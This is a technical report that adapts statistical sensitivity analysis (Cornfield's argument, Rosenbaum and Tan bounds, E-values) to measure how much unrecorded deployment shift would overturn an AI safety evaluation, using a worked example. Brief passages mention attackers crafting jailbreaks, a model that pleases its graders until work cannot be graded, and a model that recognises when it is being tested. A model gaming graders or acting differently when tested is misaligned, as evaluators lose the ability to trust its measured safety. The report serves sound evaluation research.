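# Measuring how much unseen deployment shift would overturn an AI safety evaluation

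## What a safety evaluation infers, and how hidden shift can undo it

An AI safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something that its developer or a regulator counts as unsafe. Evaluators send the system a set of inputs, score each response by a fixed rule and count the failures. If the system fails rarely enough on the test, they infer that it will also fail rarely enough in use, and the company may release it on that basis. This inference can be wrong even when the evaluators ran every test properly, because users' inputs may differ from the test inputs in ways that nobody recorded.

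Something unrecorded might overturn almost any conclusion, and sensitivity analysis is the part of statistics that measures how large it would have to be. The approach goes back to the 1950s debate over smoking and lung cancer. Three families of tools now use it. Rosenbaum bounds and E-values come from the study of cause and effect in medicine and social science, and distributionally robust evaluation comes from operations research and machine learning. Their inventors designed them for other problems, so applying them to AI safety takes some care.

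### From the test set to the world

The evaluation distribution (P) is the mix of inputs and conditions that evaluators used to test the model. The deployment distribution (Q) is the mix that the model encounters in use. Both include conditions because the same question can reach a model on its own, at the end of a forty-message conversation, or in a session where the model can send email. The failure rate, written p under P and q under Q, is the share of responses that the scoring rule counts as unsafe. The safety threshold (τ) is the failure rate above which the conclusion "safe enough" no longer holds.

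An evaluation estimates p, but the decision requires q to be below τ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for inferring the second from the first: a sample large enough to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the prompts tested. Adding more prompts of the same sort helps only with sample size.

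Practice is weak on the other two requirements. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard test set. One can predict a similar score on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed only five developers of safety benchmarks (standard test sets for safety), but found them unclear about how to deal with persistent threats to external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

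*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) goes further and treats Q as part of the claim. Developers of self-driving cars evaluate a car for particular places, weather, roads and traffic, and extending the conclusion to other conditions requires new evidence. By that standard, "the model is safe" is incomplete without the users and conditions it covers.

### The running example

Suppose evaluators send a model 10,000 test prompts, take one response to each, and score 10 responses as unsafe. The observed failure rate is 0.1%. The company has set τ at 1%, so the model seems to pass by a factor of ten. These invented figures will serve as the example for all three tools.

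Ten failures in 10,000 is partly luck. Another 10,000 prompts from the same distribution might produce seven failures, or fourteen. Statisticians call this variation sampling error and account for it with a confidence limit. Here the one-sided 95% upper limit, by the exact Clopper-Pearson method, is about 0.17%. If the true failure rate under P were 0.17%, an evaluation of this size would find ten or fewer failures only about one time in twenty, and if the true rate were higher, even less often. The evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that p is no higher than 0.17%, far below 1%.

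If the observed rate stays at 0.1%, more testing lowers the limit from about 0.47% after 1,000 prompts to 0.17% after 10,000 and 0.12% after 100,000. The limit approaches p but not q, because all the prompts came from P. A company that ran ten million of them would know p almost exactly but would have learned nothing about the distance between p and q.

Even as a statement about p, the limit is valid only if the prompts are independent draws. Many benchmarks contain families of near-paraphrases built from one template, and a model that fails on one member tends to fail on the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 5,300 independent ones.

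Whether an evaluation counts prompts or responses also matters. The model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. As Kaur observes, nobody can calculate the rate per response from this, and responses are what users receive. The running example avoids this problem by using one response per prompt.

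### A change in the mix and a change in the response

Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 prompts contained a long pasted document, that nobody noted which ones, and that five of the ten failures fell among those 100. The pasted document is a hidden feature (U), meaning a property of the inputs or their context that affects failure and that the evaluators did not record. The model fails on 5% of prompts with a pasted document and on about 0.05% of the rest, but the evaluators see only the overall rate of 0.1%. After release, one in five user prompts contains a pasted document.

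| | Failures in test | Failure rate | Share of test (P) | Share of use (Q) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted document | 5 of 100 | 5% | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| No pasted document | 5 of 9,900 | 0.05% | 99% | 80% | 0.81 |

The failure rate in use is 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.05%, or 1.04%. This crosses the threshold, even though the model's failure rate on each type of prompt is unchanged.

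The last column gives the density ratio, how many times more common an input is in deployment than in the evaluation. Weighting each of the ten test failures by its density ratio, adding them up and dividing by 10,000 again gives 1.04%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this reweighting as a remedy for covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs alone. The remedy requires the density ratios, which are unknown for a hidden feature.

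In concept shift, by contrast, the mix of inputs stays the same, but how often the same input leads to failure changes. For example, a user may type a question that appeared word for word in the test, but into a product that now lets the model browse the web, where it picks up bad instructions from a page. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that conditions may be unfamiliar even when the inputs look familiar.

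Whether an analyst sees a change in the mix or a change in the response depends on what the evaluators recorded. If they sorted prompts only by topic, they would find after release that medical questions fail more often than before, and would report a change in the response. If they had also recorded which prompts included pasted documents, they would find each kind of prompt failing exactly as often as in the test, and would report a change in the mix. The idea of a hidden feature is useful because it lets analysts treat many changes in the response as changes in the mix of something unrecorded, and so use tools designed for hidden confounders. It does not help when the developer replaces the model after the test, which calls for a new evaluation, and it works less well when the hidden feature is whatever allows a model to recognise that it is being tested.

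Shift does not always increase failures. In the example, the failure rate would fall to 0.05% if users never pasted documents. Whether a difference between P and Q matters depends on which features changed and how the model handles them.

In the most extreme case, users send inputs outside the support of the test distribution, meaning inputs that the test could never have contained. The density ratio then has a zero in its denominator, and no reweighting of test results can supply the missing failure rate. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when the supports don't match. Inputs that are barely inside the support pose nearly as serious a problem. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million draws from P. An evaluation with 10,000 prompts would miss it about 99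 times in 100, yet if it made up 1% of use, it alone would raise q to the threshold. Kaur uses an argument of this form to show that a test without failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links the two distributions. The same is true of a test with ten failures. The three tools supply an adjustable assumption of this kind, a stated limit on how far Q may depart from P.

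### Distribution shift in safety cases

People who write safety cases have described the problem mostly in words. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting, and several British industries already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why good behaviour in tests might not last. One is the black swan, a catastrophic failure on an input so rare that it didn't appear in the test but will appear in deployment, where there are far more inputs. This can happen even when P and Q are identical, so in the terms used above it is a sampling problem. The other is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the evaluation and deployment environments.

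They give three examples. Testers may put less effort than all users combined into jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get around a model's safety training. A model that behaves well in short runs may drift in long ones. A model that aims to please its graders may do fine until it gets work that people cannot grade reliably. As a safeguard, they recommend staged deployment, which means expanding the system's use in steps small enough to avoid an extreme shift and watching whether failures become more frequent. They add that this catches isolated failures better than correlated ones, where many copies of a system fail together without warning.

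A year later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) made a stable error rate an explicit premise and relied on continued training during deployment to keep it stable. The sketch acknowledges that this premise fails in high-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can cause disaster before further training corrects the model. One of the main arguments in Clymer and colleagues likewise requires that the shift from evaluation to deployment not be "extreme". A reviewer needs a scale for measuring shift to check this, and epidemiologists had already built one for a similar purpose.

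### Cornfield's answer to the hidden trait

By the late 1950s, studies had found lung cancer about nine times as often in smokers as in non-smokers, and about sixty times as often in heavy smokers (Zwahlen 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*). But nobody had assigned people to smoke at random, and in 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed that genes might dispose some people both to smoke and to get cancer. Such a hidden common cause is called a confounder. Fisher had data showing that 51% of fraternal twin pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, against 24% of identical pairs (Schield 1999, *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*).

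In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered with arithmetic. Suppose that smoking does nothing and a hidden trait does everything. People with the trait get cancer at rate a, people without it at a lower rate b. If a share s₁ of smokers and a share s₀ of non-smokers have the trait, then:

rate among smokers = b + (a − b) × s₁

rate among non-smokers = b + (a − b) × s₀

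When b is zero, the ratio of the two rates is s₁/s₀. Any b above zero adds the same amount to both rates and moves their ratio towards one. The ratio of cancer rates that the trait produces therefore can't exceed the ratio of its prevalence in the two groups. To account for a ninefold risk, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Fisher's twin figures showed a ratio of about two to one, and Schield points out that they did not measure the prevalence of a gene among smokers. Cornfield and colleagues wrote that nobody had found or suggested an agent strong enough.

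They had not proved that no sufficient confounder existed. In a 2009 commentary that Schield excerpts, the epidemiologist J. P. Vandenbroucke called the argument a possible starting point of all sensitivity analysis. He also wrote that a large ratio makes a sufficient confounder hard to think of but does not rule one out.

Applying Cornfield's argument to deployment shift is new here. Deployment replaces the smokers, the test replaces the non-smokers, and the hidden feature replaces the trait. If only the mix changes, then by the same two lines of algebra, q/p cannot exceed the share of U in deployment divided by its share in the test. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is a factor of ten, so pasted documents must be at least ten times as common in deployment as in the test. With the failure rates in the table, the exact figure is about nineteen, because prompts without a document sometimes fail too.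 Starting from the upper limit of 0.17% lowers the minimum factor to about six. A feature present in more than a tenth of the test prompts could not raise the failure rate from 0.1% to 1% by a change of mix alone, because its share in deployment cannot exceed 100%.

The analogy is imperfect because epidemiologists usually compare disease rates they have measured in two groups, while a safety evaluation often measures the failure rate in only one group, the test prompts, and compares it with a chosen threshold, τ. A confounder could explain away a difference that researchers had already observed, such as the ninefold ratio. A hidden feature of deployment would instead create a difference that nobody has observed yet. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the choice of τ. At a threshold of 0.2%, a factor of two would be enough to reverse it. Evaluations that compare two models on the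 same prompts are closer to the medical case.

### The tipping point

The factor of ten is an example of a tipping point, the smallest value of a chosen shift measure at which the conclusion reverses. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) likewise define a system's stability as the smallest change in its environment that pushes performance past a permissible level. They also draw the parallel with smoking, and they argue that engineers find it easier to say how much failure they can tolerate than to guess how much the environment will change.

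A tipping point is also useful for the decision an evaluation has to support. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that where evidence supports only a range of values, the regulator should ask whether the proposed action stays justified across the whole range. The tipping point is how wide that range can grow before the action is no longer justified across all of it. Each tool expresses the tipping point on a different scale. Rosenbaum bounds use a limit on the odds of selection, E-values use the strength of a hidden feature's associations, and distributionally robust evaluation uses a distance between P and Q.

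## Rosenbaum bounds: limiting the odds of selection

Cornfield's argument deals with one yes-or-no trait and a simple ratio of rates. *Sensitivity analysis for certain permutation inferences in matched observational studies* (Rosenbaum, 1987) offers a more general method for studies that match each treated person with an untreated person who has the same recorded traits. The two may still differ in ways that nobody measured. The method shows how much the result of a statistical test could change under a range of assumptions about those differences, and a single number, gamma (Γ), sets the range.

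### Matched pairs and hidden differences

Suppose researchers pair smokers with non-smokers of the same age, sex and occupation. If nothing else influenced who smokes, either member of a pair would have been equally likely to be the smoker, as if someone had tossed a coin, and the researchers could analyse the pairs like a randomised experiment. Γ measures the departure from the coin toss. Take two people, k and l, with the same recorded characteristics, whose probabilities of receiving the treatment are π_k and π_l. The model assumes that

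1/Γ ≤ [π_k/(1 − π_k)] ÷ [π_l/(1 − π_l)] ≤ Γ

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 2/3 means odds of two to one. Γ = 2 means that, of two people who look alike, one may have up to twice the other's odds of treatment because of something unrecorded. If one person's probability is 1/2, the other's may lie anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. The model does not limit how strongly the hidden difference affects the outcome, so Γ = 2 does not mean that the difference doubles anyone's risk of disease.

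In a pair with exactly one treated member, the chance that k is the treated one must then lie between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 1 both limits are one half, as in a fair coin toss. At Γ = 2 they are one third and two thirds.

Because nobody knows where in that interval each pair lies, the data give a range of p-values instead of one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment did nothing. A study with a p-value of 0.001 at Γ = 1 might have a range from 0.0001 to 0.02 at Γ = 2. Every value in that range is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a hidden bias of that size would not be enough to explain the result. As Γ grows, the range widens, and in every study it eventually includes values that nobody would consider significant. For smoking and lung cancer, this happens when Γ reaches about 6. If Γ is infinite, the model rules out no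 hidden bias, leaving only the general caution that association is not causation.

### From treatment to deployment

The following derivation is new to this report and is not Rosenbaum's. We pool the test inputs and the deployment inputs, and let "selection" mean that an input belongs to deployment. If the pool holds n_P test inputs and n_Q deployment inputs, the odds that an input of a given kind belongs to deployment are (n_Q/n_P) × w, where w is the density ratio for that kind. The pool sizes cancel when we compare two inputs, so the ratio of their odds of selection equals the ratio of their density ratios. Γ limits this ratio for any two inputs that are alike on every recorded feature.

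Assume for now that the evaluators recorded no features, so that all inputs count as alike. Let m be the smallest density ratio of any input. Then no density ratio exceeds Γm. Weighting the failures by their density ratios gives q, as before, and weighting the successes gives 1 − q, so

q ≤ Γm × p

1 − q ≥ m × (1 − p)

Dividing the first line by the second removes m:

q/(1 − q) ≤ Γ × p/(1 − p)

A hidden shift limited by Γ can therefore multiply the odds of failure by Γ at most. It does so when every input that leads to failure has the density ratio Γm and every other input has m. Setting q equal to the safety threshold gives the tipping point:

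Γ at the tipping point = odds(τ) ÷ odds(p)

In the running example, the odds are 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, at the threshold of 1% and 0.001/0.999, or 0.001001, at the observed rate of 0.1%. The tipping point is the ratio of the two, about 10.1. Using the upper confidence limit of 0.17% instead of the observed rate lowers it to about 5.9. An evaluator could report that the model stays under the threshold unless a hidden feature changes the odds of selection by a factor of about ten, or about six after allowing for sampling error.

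We know the actual failure rate in the pasted-documents example, so we can compare the bound with it. The density ratio is 20 for prompts with pasted documents and 0.81 for other prompts, which makes Γ about 25. At that value, the bound allows a failure rate of up to 2.4%, more than twice the actual 1.04%.

### Comparing each input with the average

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, is closely related but does not compare two individuals. *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2023) describes it as a limit on a ratio: the odds of treatment given both the recorded and the hidden features, divided by the odds given the recorded features alone. This ratio must lie between 1/Γ and Γ. In effect, the model compares each person with the average of the people who share their recorded features.

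Carried over to deployment, the pool sizes cancel as before, and what remains is the density ratio itself, after adjustment for recorded features. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding step for medical data, where a limit of Γ on the odds of treatment keeps the density ratio of the outcomes between 1/Γ and Γ as well. They also work out the worst case for any such pair of limits. Applied to a failure rate, their formula gives

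largest possible q = the smaller of Γ × p and 1 − (1 − p)/Γ

When failures are rare, Γ × p is the smaller, and the tipping point is τ/p. In the running example this is exactly 10.

The figures 10 and 10.1 describe the same worst-case deployment, in which failing inputs are ten times as common as in the test and all others are 0.991 times as common. Tan's scale compares the increase in failing inputs with the average change across all test inputs, which gives 10. Rosenbaum's compares it with the change in the other inputs, which gives 10.1. The two scales differ more when failures are frequent. If a model failed on 20% of test prompts and the threshold were 50%, the tipping point would be 4 on Rosenbaum's scale and 2.5 on Tan's for the same shift.

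As Jin and colleagues note, any situation that satisfies Rosenbaum's model at some Γ also satisfies Tan's at the same Γ, because an average lies between the extremes. The reverse does not hold, because under Tan's model one input can be Γ times as common as the average while another is Γ times rarer, so they differ by a factor of Γ². A report that gives "Γ = 3" without naming the model is therefore ambiguous.

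Medical researchers tend to consider modest values of Γ. According to Jin and colleagues, recent analyses often assume a Γ between 1 and 5, and in one of them a value below 3 overturned an average effect. In their own data on a programme meant to change students' mindset, only 7.2% of students still showed evidence of an individual benefit at a Γ of 2. A tipping point of ten is high by those standards, but a product launch may change the mix of inputs far more than a doctor's judgement changes the mix of patients.

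### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one, and the arithmetic for this comparison is the closest to Rosenbaum's original. Suppose models A and B answer the same prompts. A alone fails on 12, B alone fails on 30, and both pass or both fail on the rest. The prompts where they agree add equally to both failure rates, however common those prompts are in deployment, so only the 42 disagreements affect the ranking.

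A looks safer than B because A alone fails on 12 prompts and B alone fails on 30. Deployment would reverse this ranking if users sent enough of the prompts on which only A fails. In the worst case, each of those 12 prompts carries Γ times the weight of each of the 30. The totals are equal when 12Γ = 30, so the point estimate reverses once Γ exceeds 2.5.

The 42 disagreements are also a small sample. If the models were equally safe and nothing had shifted, each disagreement would be equally likely to go against either model, and the chance of 30 or more going against B would be 0.004. To allow for a hidden shift, suppose that B is no worse than A in deployment. Under P, failures by B alone can be at most Γ times as common as failures by A alone, so the chance that a given disagreement goes against B is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The worst-case p-value is the probability that a binomial count with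 42 trials and success probability Γ/(1 + Γ) is at least 30.

| Γ | Largest chance that a disagreement goes against B | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.026 |
| 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The p-value crosses 5% at a Γ of about 1.37 for a one-sided test, or about 1.24 for a two-sided test. Rosenbaum's model gives the same binomial bound for matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes. Both models here receive every prompt, so the uncertainty is about which prompts users will send, rather than which member of a pair received the treatment, as in medicine.

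A developer who reports only the 2.5 overstates the evidence. Between 1.37 and 2.5 the data still favour A, but chance and a hidden shift together could explain the result. A larger evaluation narrows this gap. With ten times as many disagreements in the same proportion, 300 against 120, the result would stay significant up to about 2.1. Rosenbaum later used the term "design sensitivity" for the amount of hidden bias that a research design could withstand with a very large sample. Here it is 2.5, and adding prompts from the same distribution would not raise it.

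On Tan's scale the ranking reverses at only 1.58, the square root of 2.5, because the prompts that hurt A can become more common than average while the prompts that hurt B become rarer. This number isn't comparable with the 10 for a single model, which is about staying below a threshold. A model can be safely below the threshold even if a small shift would erase its lead over a rival.

### Adjusting for recorded features first

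Γ covers only what the evaluators did not record. They should compare what they did record directly with usage data before turning to worst cases.

Suppose the evaluators drew half of the 10,000 prompts from single questions and half from long conversations, and recorded which was which. The model failed once in 5,000 single questions, or 0.02%, and nine times in 5,000 conversations, or 0.18%. The overall rate is still 0.1%. Usage logs then show that long conversations make up 90% of deployment. If nothing else has changed, the failure rate in use is

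0.10 × 0.02% + 0.90 × 0.18% = 0.164%

The tipping point falls from 10 to 6.1 on Tan's scale, and from 10.1 to about 6.2 on Rosenbaum's. The recorded shift has already multiplied the failure rate by 1.64, which leaves a factor of only about six as a margin against hidden features. Those features now have to operate within each group, among conversations that look alike or single questions that look alike.

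Adjustment can also enlarge the margin. If single questions made up 90% of use, the adjusted rate would be 0.036% and the tipping point about 28. Either way, adjustment loses some precision, because the estimate for conversations depends on only nine failures. Replacing each group's rate with its own 95% upper limit raises the adjusted rate for the conversation-heavy deployment to 0.29% and lowers the tipping point to about 3.4. This is cautious because it assumes that the true rates in both groups are at their upper limits.

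An evaluator can use different values of Γ for different groups of inputs. If single questions come through a new product and conversations come from long-standing customers, the evaluator might allow a factor of 20 for the first group and 5 for the second. On Tan's scale, the deployment failure rate could then be at most 0.10 × 0.4% + 0.90 × 0.9%, or 0.85%, which is still below the threshold.

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, study how well a prediction model performs in a target population for which they have people's characteristics but not their outcomes. A company with usage logs but no safety labels is in much the same position. The standard approach adjusts for the recorded characteristics and assumes that nothing else differs. Steingrimsson and colleagues knew of no earlier sensitivity analysis of this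 assumption for prediction model performance.

Their method, an exponential tilt, multiplies the probability of each outcome y in the source population by a factor that grows with y, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of the outcome in the target population are e^η times the odds in the source population. The analyst varies η (eta), and η = 0 means that nothing hidden has shifted. For failures in the running example, the threshold corresponds to an e^η of 10.1, or an η of about 2.3.

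The tilt closely resembles the Rosenbaum bound because it assumes the bound's worst case. Its parameter η fixes the size of the shift in the odds, whereas Γ allows any shift up to a limit, in either direction. Steingrimsson and colleagues also rewrite the tilt as a selection model, in which the odds of belonging to the target population depend on the outcome as well as the recorded characteristics.

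They tried the method on patients with stable heart disease. Some had agreed to random assignment to surgery or medication, and others had declined and chosen their own treatment. The team built a model to predict death within ten years, using half of the 430 surgery patients who had declined randomisation. They tested it on the other half, then estimated how well it would work for the 337 surgery patients in the randomised group. To choose a range for η, they assumed that the randomised group's ten-year death rate was between half and double the 18.6% among those who had declined, which gave values from −0.95 to 1.25. Across that range, the model's Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better) ran from 0.11 to 0.27.

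Setting η from a plausible range of outcomes is attractive in medicine because doctors often have a fair idea of a death rate, even in a group that nobody has followed up. In the heart study, a guess about the death rate helped to bound the prediction error. The method works less well for a safety evaluation, because the outcome is failure and the quantity of interest is the failure rate itself. A developer who could already give a credible range for that rate would not need η. The method fits better when the outcome differs from the error, for example when a filter predicts which requests are harmful and the developer has some idea how many harmful requests to expect.

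### Bounds on the outcomes

*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) limits the hidden feature's effect on outcomes without describing the feature itself. The paper studies medical trials whose participants differ from later patients. In its example, an unmeasured gene variant that alters the response to a blood-pressure drug is present in 15% of trial participants and 25% of later patients. Among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same treatment, the limit requires any outcome to be between 1/Λ and Λ (lambda) times as common in the target population as in the trial.

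For a yes-or-no failure, this gives the same formula as Tan's model and, in the running example, the same tipping point of 10. Its advantage is in evaluations that grade the harm in each response instead of counting failures. Asiaee and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every outcome above some cut-off is Λ times as common as before and every outcome below it is Λ times rarer. Evaluators can therefore compute the bound by sorting the outcomes by harm and moving as much weight as possible to the most harmful ones.

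Suppose nine responses have harm scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4, with an average of 1. At Λ = 2 the three highest scores count double and the other six count half, which keeps the total weight at nine. The worst-case average is (2 × 7 + 0.5 × 2)/9, or 1.67. It is less than 2 because the extra weight on the top three is taken from the other six, two of which were also mildly harmful.

They define a tipping point, Λ*, as the smallest Λ at which the range of possible treatment effects includes zero, and compare it to Rosenbaum's Γ. Their simulations illustrate why a larger test set cannot replace this analysis. They simulated a shift in a hidden feature and computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval that ignored it. The interval contained the true effect about half the time with 200 trial participants, but less than 10% of the time with 5,000, because it had narrowed around the wrong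 value. In a simulated trial of 500 participants, their bounds contained the true effect in 98% of runs at Λ = 1.4 and in all runs from Λ = 1.6 upwards.

Limiting outcomes directly has another advantage for AI evaluation. Asiaee and colleagues point out that outcomes may also shift because routine care delivers a different version of the treatment from the trial, and Λ covers this too. For a language model, the equivalent is concept shift, such as the effect of a new browsing tool. A limit on the mix of inputs covers concept shift only if someone redescribes it as a hidden feature.

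Their method lets the two arms of a trial shift independently, which makes comparisons much easier to overturn. If models A and B also failed together on 20 prompts, B would have 50 failures in all and A would have 32, and a Λ of 1.25 would be enough to make them equal. If only the mix of prompts changes, the 20 shared failures cancel and the required Λ is 1.58. The right figure depends on whether deployment changes only the prompts or also how each model responds to them.

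The published method doesn't provide a confidence interval that combines sampling error with the hidden shift, so an evaluator has to add one, for instance by starting from an upper limit as in the running example. Asiaee and colleagues also haven't applied the method to a real trial yet.

### What a finite Γ assumes

Each of these bounds requires a maximum density ratio, and for whole inputs there may not be a useful one. A template that one large customer sends thousands of times a day might turn up once in a billion draws from the evaluation distribution. If Γ is large enough to cover every such case, the bound permits almost any failure rate.

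One can avoid part of this difficulty by reading the tipping point as an average. The same weighting that produced the bound also gives an exact equation for any change in the mix of inputs:

odds(q) ÷ odds(p) = average density ratio of failing inputs ÷ average density ratio of passing inputs

The conclusion of the running example reverses when deployment over-represents failing inputs, on average, 10.1 times as much as passing ones. This condition depends on averages rather than on the maximum density ratio. With the pasted documents, the ratio of the averages was 10.5, just past the tipping point, although the largest density ratio was about 25 times the smallest. However, the averages cover every input that P could produce, including rare failing inputs that the test never drew.

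The equation also requires every deployment input to lie within the test's support. Steingrimsson and colleagues list this among their conditions and note that analysts can in principle check it against the recorded features, but that this is hard when there are many features. Free text has an enormous number of them. Choosing a finite Γ assumes that no deployment input falls outside the test's support, but provides no evidence for that assumption.

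The most common complaint about Rosenbaum's model is that it is too pessimistic. It limits how strongly the hidden feature affects selection but allows the feature to predict the outcome perfectly, which real features seldom do. In the running example, only 5% of the prompts with a pasted document led to failure. For pasted documents alone to bring the failure rate to 1%, their odds of selection would have to be about 23.5 times those of other prompts. An evaluator who applied the bound's tipping point of 10.1 to this feature would stop trusting the conclusion at less than half that ratio.

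The bound is still the tightest possible when the only assumption is a limit on selection. For each value of Γ, some deployment allowed by that assumption reaches the bound, so a tighter one would be wrong for that deployment. If the tipping point is below the expected shift, this argument has not shown that the model is safe, but the model may still be safe.

Perfect prediction is also less far-fetched for AI systems than for patients. People who attack a language model choose prompts because those prompts make it fail, whereas nobody starts smoking because of a tumour they will develop later. Attackers try variations until one works, then reuse it and pass it on. Their selection depends directly on failure, which is the worst case in Rosenbaum's model. The complaint that perfect prediction is far-fetched is much stronger for ordinary users who have no interest in making the model misbehave.

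Evaluators can partly test how much the input determines failure by running the same prompts again. Language models usually produce their responses with some randomness, which no feature of the input can predict. If every prompt had the same 0.1% chance of failure, changing the mix of prompts would not alter the failure rate, whatever the value of Γ. If the ten failing prompts fail again nearly every time, the input largely determines the failure, and evaluators should take the worst case seriously. If they rarely fail again, much of the observed failure was chance. E-values would then give a fairer account of the risk, because they add a limit on how strongly a hidden feature affects failure.

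## E-values: how strong a hidden feature must be

A hidden feature raises the failure rate in deployment only if it is more common there than in the test and also makes failure more likely. In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, Ding and VanderWeele (2015) quantified these two associations and proved a limit on how far they can together distort a comparison, which the E-value summarizes as a single number.

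### The bounding factor

Ding and VanderWeele wrote for epidemiologists who compare people with and without some exposure and fear that an unmeasured confounder explains the difference. In the notation used here, a is how many times more common the confounder is among exposed people than among unexposed people. If the confounder has several levels, a refers to the level with the largest imbalance. The other number, b, is how many times higher the risk of the outcome is at the confounder's worst level than at its best, among people with the same exposure. Both describe what remains after the researchers have adjusted for everything they recorded. The confounder can then inflate the ratio of the two groups' risks by at most

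B = ab/(a + b − 1)

This bounding factor is smaller than people tend to expect. It is 1.33 when both associations are 2, and 5.26 when both are 10.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, apply it to a study in which formula-fed infants died of respiratory infections 3.9 times as often as breastfed infants. The study had not adjusted for smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a ratio of at least 2.4, so confounding of that strength could not explain the whole difference.

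A sceptic may reply that the researchers picked 4 and 2 because those numbers make the result look safe. VanderWeele and Ding therefore ask how strong both associations would have to be, if they were equal, to explain the whole ratio. Setting a equal to b and solving gives

E-value = B + √(B(B − 1))

where B is now the ratio that needs explaining. For 3.9 the E-value is about 7.2, and for the lower confidence limit of 1.8 it is 3.0. The lowest possible value is 1, which means that the result needs no confounding to explain it away. (Some statisticians use "e-values" in place of p-values, but those are unrelated.) If one association is weaker than the E-value, the other must be stronger. Neither can be weaker than the ratio itself, which is Cornfield's condition again.

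Ding and VanderWeele admit that the words "without assumptions" in the 2015 title need some care. Stating how strong a confounder must be requires no assumptions about it, but claiming that no confounder is that strong does.

### The deployment version

This report extends E-values from confounding to deployment. Let a be the hidden feature's largest density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any of its values is more common in deployment than in the test. Let b be the ratio of the failure rate at the feature's worst value to the failure rate at its best. The extension assumes that, at each value of the feature, the model fails equally often in the test and in deployment.

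Call the lowest of these failure rates m, so that the highest is bm. Some values of the feature have failure rates above m, and deployment can multiply the weight of that excess by a at most. The overall failure rate also cannot exceed the highest rate. Therefore

q − m ≤ a(p − m)

q ≤ bm

By the second line, m is at least q/b. Substituting this into the first line and rearranging gives

q/p ≤ ab/(a + b − 1)

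This is Ding and VanderWeele's bounding factor, with deployment as the exposed group and the test as the unexposed group. The argument holds for a feature with any number of values, so the feature may be a combination of many features.

In the running example, the failure rate has to rise from 0.1% to 1%, so B is 10 and the E-value is 10 + √90, or about 19.5. A hidden feature could bring the model to its threshold if it were 19.5 times as common in deployment as in the test and also multiplied the failure rate by 19.5, but not if both factors were smaller. Starting from the upper confidence limit of 0.17% reduces B to 5.9 and the E-value to about 11.2.

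VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, explain what the figure for a confidence limit guarantees, and their reasoning also applies here. If the evaluators repeated the test many times and recalculated the figure each time, at most 5% of those tests would have a and b both below the figure and q above the threshold.

As with Γ, adjusting for recorded features changes the starting failure rate. The adjusted rate for conversation-heavy use is 0.164%, which gives an E-value of about 11.7.

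For the pasted documents, a is 20 and b, the ratio of the two failure rates, is 99. B is then 16.8, so the deployment failure rate could be at most 1.68%. Rosenbaum's bound was 2.4%, and the actual rate was 1.04%.

### How common the feature has to be

Most of the gap between 1.68% and 1.04% arises because the formula ignores how common the feature is. A yes-or-no feature reaches the bound only if it is present in every deployment prompt and in a share 1/a of the test prompts. For an E-value of 19.5, that share is about 5%. The model would fail on 1% of prompts with the feature and on 0.05% of the others, so about five of the ten failures in the test would come from the roughly 500 prompts with the feature. An evaluator who read the transcripts of all ten failures might well notice what those five had in common.

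If the feature's share is s in the test and t in deployment, the exact ratio is

q/p = [1 + (b − 1)t] ÷ [1 + (b − 1)s]

The table compares the b that the bounding factor requires with the b that would really bring the failure rate to 1%.

| Share of test (s) | Share of use (t) | a | b by the bounding factor | b actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 100% | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 11 | 11 |
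| 1% | 50% | 50 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 19 | 91 |
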